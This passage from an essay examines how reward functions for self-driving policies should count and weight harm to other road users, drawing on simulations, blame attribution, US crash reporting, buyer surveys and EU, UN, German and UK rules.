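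The designer can instead add distraction by hand. If B brakes hard in half of cut-ins and C fails to stop in 1% of those cases, one cut-in in 200 leads to a crash. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 20% takes about 25 crashes, or 5,000 cut-ins, which a large simulator can easily run. The 1% is a guess, but an error in it changes the risk of every cut-in by roughly the same factor, so the policy can still learn which cut-ins are worse.

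### Compared with what?

Even with a perfect simulator, it is unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the ego vehicle, because that depends on what it could have done instead. Suppose it is approaching a slow lorry, with a van close behind. The total risk to other people is 6 if it cuts in now, 2 if it waits for a bigger gap, as a careful human driver would, and 1 if it stays behind the lorry. If it brakes hard, the risk is 4, mostly to the people in the van.

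If the reward charges only for making others worse off than under a chosen baseline, as Sun and colleagues' courtesy term does, the charges are:

| Baseline | Cut in now | Wait for a bigger gap | Stay behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard (risk 4) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful human driver (risk 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping lane (risk 1) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| No ego vehicle (risk 0) | 6 | 2 | 1 |

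The penalty for the same cut-in ranges from 2 to 6 depending on the baseline, which can change what the vehicle does. Suppose the delay penalty is 3 for waiting and 5 for staying behind the lorry, and the ego vehicle's own risk is the same for all three options, so it is left out of the totals. At β = 1, the braking baseline gives totals of 2 for cutting in, 3 for waiting and 5 for staying, so the vehicle cuts in. With any of the other baselines, it waits for a bigger gap.

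The braking baseline fails because the penalty, as with the driver on the ramp, gives the car no credit for leaving others safer than braking would.

The harm attributed to a manoeuvre also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the ego vehicle has approached the lorry so fast that it can only brake hard, which puts a risk of 4 on others, or cut in, which puts a risk of 6 on them. Compared with braking, cutting in adds 2. But five seconds earlier the vehicle could have eased off and put a risk of only 1 on others, and compared with that, cutting in adds 5. If training always starts the comparison at the last moment, the policy can learn to drive into situations where every option is bad, because the reward never penalises it for getting there.

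A simulated alternative is also uncertain. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that what-if simulations predict what could have happened and can't establish exactly what would have happened. It suggests assigning probabilities to a range of human responses. A designer could do this by running the lane-keeping alternative many times, with different reactions from B and C, and averaging the harm.

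Outside driving, researchers have studied the similar problem of side effects, the unintended changes a learning agent makes while pursuing its own goal. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues reward an agent partly for how well others can still pursue their goals after it has acted. The agent doesn't know those goals, so it uses a range of possible goals. One version of the reward counts only others' losses compared with the starting situation.

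In driving, such a reward could register the crash between B and C, because neither can easily continue its journey. But it would also register a crash the ego vehicle had nothing to do with, and it wouldn't measure injury unless the assumed goals included staying unhurt.

### Dividing the blame

C's driver was looking at a phone, so it seems unfair to blame the ego vehicle for the whole crash. But the usual test of causation, whether the crash would have happened without a given action, doesn't divide the blame. The crash wouldn't have happened if the ego vehicle had kept its lane, if B had braked more gently or if C's driver had been watching. Chockler and Halpern's (2004) formal measure assigns full responsibility to anyone who could have prevented the outcome without anyone else acting differently, so all three would be fully responsible.

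Another method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could have acted. Take these invented crash probabilities, leaving B out:

| | C's driver attentive | C's driver distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle keeps its lane | 0% | 4% |
| Ego vehicle cuts in | 0% | 44% |

Cutting in adds 40 percentage points if C's driver is distracted and none if the driver is attentive. The average, 20 points, is the ego vehicle's share of the 44, and the other 24 are attributed to C's driver.

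This is a poor basis for a reward, though it may be a fair way to divide the cost of repairs. The policy could have removed 40 points by keeping its lane, so charging it for 20 has the same effect as halving the weight on harm to others. Charging nothing because C's driver was at fault would be worse. The policy could then learn that cutting in front of a car carries no penalty when the driver behind that car is distracted.

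Rules of conduct can be applied without dividing responsibility for harm among the vehicles. With the same response time and braking rates as in the earlier example, Mobileye's formula would require about 76 metres between B and the ego vehicle at these speeds. The ego vehicle left 16 metres, which breaches the rule whether or not C hits B, but the size of the shortfall doesn't measure the danger to C.

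### What US crash reports cover

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact. This definition is in its crash-reporting rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025. The companies named in the order must report crashes in which automated driving was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash onward.

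The company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle needs towing. This applies even if the automated vehicle and its occupants were unaffected. The company reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It doesn't have to report a contact-free crash with less damage than that and none of the serious outcomes.

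The company also has to know about the crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces a case like the one above. In October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in its lane with its indicator on, waiting to move into a left-turn lane. A car and an SUV stopped behind it, and a second SUV then hit the first. The Waymo car wasn't touched, and Waymo learned of the car's alleged contribution on November 3.

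The share of that crash attributed to Waymo depends on the baseline its car is compared with. If the baseline is driving on and missing the turn, the whole crash is attributed to Waymo, because the queue wouldn't have formed. If the baseline is a careful human driver who would also have stopped, none of it is. The first two drivers stopped safely, which suggests that the second SUV's driver could have stopped too.

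In another case, a Waymo car had stopped where vehicles were joining US 101. Four vehicles drove around it in just over two minutes. A Honda SUV then tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

These cases show that contact-free harm happens, but not how often. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) says that the main field for the other party in the federal data describes what the automated vehicle came into contact with. In the San Francisco report, that field reads "Other, see Narrative", so a researcher would have to find such crashes by reading the companies' accounts.

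Those accounts can be misleading. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 reported crashes from 2021 to 2026 and used a language model to classify them from their narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. For the same reason, a count of crashes that automated vehicles contributed to without making contact could be too low if it relied on these narratives.

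Jang's data also show that fault is hard to infer from who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, other vehicles ran into driverless vehicles about eight times as often as driverless vehicles ran into them. For human drivers the ratio was one to one. This suggests that driverless vehicles seldom hit the car in front, but a vehicle that brakes abruptly would also be hit more often.

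Jang finds no sign of that, because driverless vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. However, this can't rule out abrupt braking, since a vehicle hit while slowing down isn't stationary.

Crash rates are even harder to measure. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. A researcher could divide the number of Waymo's contact-free crashes by its 271 million miles, but there would be no human rate to compare the result with, so Waymo leaves these crashes out of its own injury statistics.

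### A noisy term or none

Sceptics can argue that a badly measured term for harm to others would teach the policy the wrong behaviour. A policy trained on log replay could learn that other drivers never brake for it, while one trained in formula-driven traffic could learn that they always stop in time. The usual reply is that leaving the term out is also a choice, because it gives harm to others a weight of zero.

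The reply holds whenever the term underestimates the harm, because an underestimate is never worse than leaving the term out. Suppose a cut-in adds a risk of 4 to others, and the designer wants to count that risk in full. The vehicle should then cut in only if the time saved is worth more than 4. If the reward function counts the added risk as 1, the vehicle wrongly cuts in when the time saved is worth between 1 and 4. With no term for harm to others, it wrongly cuts in for any saving up to 4.

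An overestimate can be worse. If the reward function counts the added risk as 12, the vehicle avoids cut-ins that save time worth between 4 and 12. A designer can correct either an overestimate or an underestimate by changing the weight, provided the error is about the same factor for every manoeuvre. Random errors slow learning but matter less because they tend to average out over many repetitions.

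But no weight can correct a term that ranks manoeuvres in the wrong order. Suppose one lane change makes B brake at 5 m/s² with C 100 metres behind, and another makes B brake at 3 m/s² with C only 5 metres behind. A penalty on B's hard braking is smaller for the second. But if B slows by 8 m/s in both cases, and C's driver eventually brakes as hard as B, C's driver can look away for 12.5 seconds without hitting B in the first case and only about 0.6 seconds in the second. Raising the weight on B's braking would push the policy further towards the more dangerous manoeuvre. A penalty based on how long C's driver can safely look away would rank the two correctly.

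## Who should set the weight: buyers, manufacturers or the law

A designer who can measure harm to others still needs a weight for it in the reward function. Buyers, manufacturers and governments all have some claim to set that weight. Extending the merge example to two drivers shows what can go wrong if each buyer sets their own.

### Two commuters, two ramps

Suppose two commuters, A and B, meet at two ramps every day. At one, A merges in front of B, and at the other, B merges in front of A. As before, merging early puts a risk of 2 on the merging driver and 6 on the other, while waiting puts 3 and 1 on them. Each commuter's daily total is then:

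| | B merges early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A merges early | A 8, B 8 | A 3, B 9 |
| A waits | A 9, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A and B are each 1 unit better off merging early, whatever the other does. But if both merge early, each bears 8 units, twice as much as if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Waiting makes A 1 unit worse off and B 5 units better off.

A common rule requiring β above 0.2 would solve the problem, because both cars would then wait. In general, if merging early lowers the ego vehicle's risk by s and raises someone else's by k, the ego vehicle waits when β is above s/k. Merging early lowers the combined risk only when s is greater than k, so β = 1 always gives the lower total. A β above 1 can make both commuters worse off. If merging early lowers the ego vehicle's risk by 3 and raises the other driver's by 2, cars with β = 2 wait, and each commuter gives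 up a saving of 3 to avoid an added risk of 2, a net loss of 1.

This argument depends on people switching roles. A commuter is sometimes the driver in front and sometimes the driver behind, and so gains from a rule that binds both. But pedestrians pose almost no danger to people in cars, so someone who never walks gains nothing from a rule that protects pedestrians. The case for binding that person has to rest on fairness.

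If one robotaxi company ran both cars, it would have a reason to make them wait even without a rule, because its passengers would bear 8 units of risk a day when both cars waited and 16 when both merged early. The company would have weaker reasons to protect people in other companies' cars, mainly liability and bad publicity.

### A knob for the owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed letting the user set the weight. Their knob governs crashes that the car can't avoid, and runs from egoistic (β below 1) through impartial to altruistic (β above 1). Their reasons are partly legal. Many legal systems excuse a driver who endangers a stranger to save their own life in an emergency. A programmer who writes the same decision into a car months earlier is in no danger, so the excuse doesn't apply. With a knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice.

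An owner who sets the weight at home isn't in danger at the time. The law can excuse a driver who has only a second to react, but the owner has plenty of time to decide. The setting also affects pedestrians, who have no say in it.

A control for setting the weight would be easy to build, since at least one learned policy already takes the SVO angle as an input. Explaining a setting to the owner would be harder, because its effect depends on the progress reward.

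In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) use the prisoner's dilemma to argue against letting people choose their own car's ethics setting. When others choose selfish settings, even people who would prefer a considerate one have a reason to choose a selfish one too, and everyone ends up less safe. They want the state to require a setting that minimises overall harm, which they argue is in each person's own interest.

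The two-commuter game supports them only if buyers care very little about strangers. A commuter who gives the other's risk more than a fifth of the weight they give their own would choose to wait, whatever the other did. The two proposals are compatible, because the law could set a minimum β and let owners choose a higher one.

### What people say they would buy

Surveys suggest that many buyers would choose to protect themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred their own car to protect its passengers. They were also less willing to buy a car that the government required to minimise deaths, with a median likelihood of buying of 21 on a scale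 from 0 to 100, compared with 59 for an unregulated car.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could therefore cost lives by putting people off a safer technology. Some invented figures show how. Suppose that over some distance human drivers cause 100 injuries, self-protective automated cars 22 and regulated ones 20. If unregulated automated cars do 59% of the driving, the total is

0.59 × 22 + 0.41 × 100 = 54

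With the rule, automated cars would have to do at least 57.5% of the driving to match that. At 21%, injuries would rise to about 83. (A survey rating isn't a market share, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car at all, so the real effect could be much smaller.)

Later experiments suggest that the preference isn't fixed. Huang, Greene and Bazerman's *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019) reports that imagining they were equally likely to be anyone in the crash made people more favourable to cars that save the larger number. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) found that people also became more willing to buy such a car when the questions led them to consider both the passenger's position and the pedestrian's. The commuters in the game are in a similar position, since each is on both sides of a merge every day.

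In all these scenarios someone is almost certain to die, whereas a merge trades small risks. Krügel and Uhl's German survey, which found that respondents were willing to accept some risk for others, is better evidence about β in ordinary driving.

### Driving styles already on sale

Some owners can already choose how assertively their car drives. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to its supervised self-driving software, and said it drove faster and was quicker to change lanes than the existing Hurry profile. NHTSA told Reuters that it was gathering more information from Tesla, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws.

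The regulator had been more involved in 2022, when Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove a function that let them roll slowly through all-way stop signs. Tesla's description of its Assertive profile had mentioned rolling stops.

These profiles don't let owners set the weight on harm to others, but choosing one can have the same effect as changing that weight. In the merge example, a car with λ fixed at 1/2 waits if the delay penalty c is below 2 and merges early if c is above 2. A faster profile that raised c from 1 to 3 would put 5 more units of risk on the other driver, with λ unchanged.

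Regulators can hold the driver responsible because these are assistance systems. Under a United Nations regulation on driver control assistance, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". Regulators can't do this when a car has no driver.

A manufacturer could choose the weight instead. It knows better than any buyer how the weight affects the car's behavior, but it also has to sell cars, which gives it a reason to favor their passengers. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told Car and Driver that the company's automated cars would save the people inside. After an outcry, the parent company Daimler disowned the remark, saying that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. Yet any system that chooses between endangering its passengers and endangering a pedestrian weighs one against the other, even if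 no one specified the weight.

### What the law requires

The most direct rule is in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. Under point 2.1.1.2 of its Annex II, the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it.

That wording still stands. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to cover automated valet parking, but did not change Annex II. Few cars come under the clause so far. The EU's approval scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The EU has started to lift that limit, beginning with valet parking.

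Two neighbouring clauses also affect how a designer may count harm. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics. But its strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should take road users' vulnerability into account. Treating a pedestrian as more exposed than someone in a car fits both clauses, because exposure depends on how a person is travelling. Including age would make the harm estimate more accurate, because an elderly pedestrian is more likely than a younger one to die from the same impact, but using that estimate to choose between two people looks like the weighting that the regulation forbids.

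The regulation's general safety standard gives outsiders less protection. It defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries inside their vehicles and 10 outside over some distance, and an automated car causes 2 inside and 12 outside. The total falls from 20 to 14, so the car could meet the standard while making the roads more dangerous for everyone else. The non-subordination clause matters because it addresses how the risk is divided.

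German law also ranks human life first. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, translate a clause of the Road Traffic Act that requires a vehicle facing unavoidable alternative harms to consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. The clause doesn't distinguish between people inside and outside the vehicle. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving went further in its non-binding 2017 guidelines, holding that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who don't. Applied to a passenger and a bystander, this rule is closer to a ban on sacrificing the bystander than to any value of β.

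The German implementing rules are less consistent. One provision bars vehicles from endangering life and limb, which Nolte and colleagues point out is impossible for any vehicle on a public road. Another allows the level of risk typical of local traffic. The rules also require a TTC above 3 seconds at junctions, unless the manufacturer justifies a lower one with a systematic safety assessment. Li and Okhrin's standard policy, with its TTC of 0.4 seconds, would fall far below that limit.

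The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is again a standard for overall safety, so a car could meet it while shifting some risk onto others, unless the principles address how risk is shared. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that the Act still needed secondary legislation and guidance in July 2026.

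The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the newest rules on 24 June 2026. They consist of Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 remains a draft until the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. Earlier, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

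Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the parallel regulation, which says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical limits. The word "cause" could cover collisions between other vehicles, such as one car hitting another after the self-driving car cuts in.

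Regulation No. 185 also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the UK proposed guidance in April 2026 under which normal interaction wouldn't breach this rule, even when others have to adapt their speed. One example is joining from an on-ramp, so a car could merge in a way that makes the driver behind slow down. Under the EU regulation, vehicles should similarly avoid disrupting the flow of traffic.

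These rules treat slowing a neighbour very differently from injuring one, a distinction that many published reward functions blur. They also discourage excessive caution. A car that weighted harm to others so heavily that it stopped at the end of every ramp might protect the driver behind but still break the rule on disruption.

### What non-subordination means for β

The EU clause most naturally means that a risk to a life outside the vehicle must count at least as much as an equal risk to a life inside, so β must be at least 1. The Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, a legal commentary, reads the clause as valuing all human lives equally, whether people are inside or outside the vehicle, which would make β exactly 1. But the wording sets only a minimum, so a designer could still give more weight to people outside. The clause also covers only life, and leaves open how the reward should weigh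 minor injuries or delay.

Meeting that minimum takes more care when several others share a fixed total weight. If n others share λ equally, each counts as much as the ego vehicle only if

λ / n ≥ 1 − λ, or λ ≥ n / (n + 1)

With four others nearby, λ has to be at least 0.8. The setting that looks impartial, λ = 1/2, would subordinate each of them.

It is less clear when the clause applies. It comes under the heading of critical scenarios and emergency operation, which the regulation defines as a response to events that need prompt action to limit harm to health or property. Unlike the clause just before it, on personal characteristics, it isn't limited to unavoidable risks. It probably covers emergencies in general, including those in which the car can still avoid a crash, but not routine driving.

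A designer who accepts that reading might use a β of 0.1 in routine driving and 1 in emergencies. But if the reward function penalizes only actual injuries, at the moment of impact, nearly all the penalties fall in emergencies and carry the higher weight. Training passes those penalties back to the earlier actions that led to them, so the policy learns to merge as if β were always 1.

If the reward instead penalizes estimated risk at every step, the lower weight applies to the decision to merge. The penalty is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 for merging early and 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1 for waiting, so the car merges early. The higher weight applies only once the driver behind is in trouble. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same reading of the law and build cars that drive quite differently.

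A penalty on the self-driving car's own collisions is hard to reconcile with the clause, even in emergencies, because a policy could learn to avoid a collision by forcing two other vehicles to collide.

A minimum β also achieves little if the progress reward is large. At β = 1, the penalty is 8 for merging early and 4 + c for waiting, so the car still merges early whenever the delay penalty c is above 4. The EU regulation covers this separately by requiring vehicles to give the highest priority to protecting human life in normal traffic too. Taken literally, that requirement would prevent any car from driving, but Nolte and colleagues think the regulation can be read as allowing some trade-off between safety and mobility. That reading leaves the manufacturer to choose c, within the overall safety standard.

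An approval authority could test for subordination without seeing the reward function. If a car picks an option that lowers its passengers' risk by s and raises others' risk by k, and the options are otherwise equal, its β is at most s/k. A car that raises a cyclist's risk by 3 to lower its passengers' risk by 1 therefore has a β of at most a third. Emergencies suit this test because a few seconds of delay hardly matter in them, whereas in routine traffic a car might merge early only because its delay penalty is large. Good behaviour is less informative, since a car that waits in the merge example, with no delay penalty, could have any β above 0.2.

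### Whether the law reaches training

None of these provisions sets a value for β or prescribes a reward function. They mostly govern what the vehicle does on the road. The EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics comes closest to regulating the design. An auditor could check a reward function for a term based on age, for example. Manufacturers seeking EU approval must also describe their software architecture and how they arrived at the system's logic, so an authority could ask about the weight on others. But the regulation doesn't specify which answers are acceptable.

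The UN rules involve regulators earlier, through audits of how a manufacturer manages safety from development onwards. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these audits, the manufacturer's documented safety argument and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests. A careful auditor might well ask how the manufacturer chose its reward function, but nothing requires the manufacturer to count harm to others separately.

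Some governments want to look more closely at learned systems. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed requiring manufacturers to have an AI management system covering data and model development, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would regulate how the company organises the work but set no technical requirements for the model. Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own rules. It is concerned that investigators can't easily see how such a model reached a decision or trace the cause of a crash. The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems, but NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance.

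There are good reasons to regulate how a car drives instead of its reward function. A manufacturer could set β to a required value of 1 and then cancel its effect by raising the progress reward or underestimating harm to others. A driving policy with no explicit weight could still be safe because a separate check, such as Mobileye's distance rules, blocks its dangerous actions. But a driving standard based on total risk would let a manufacturer offset danger to pedestrians with extra safety for passengers. Regulators could prevent that by setting separate limits on the risk to people inside and outside the vehicle, and let the manufacturer find a reward that meets both.
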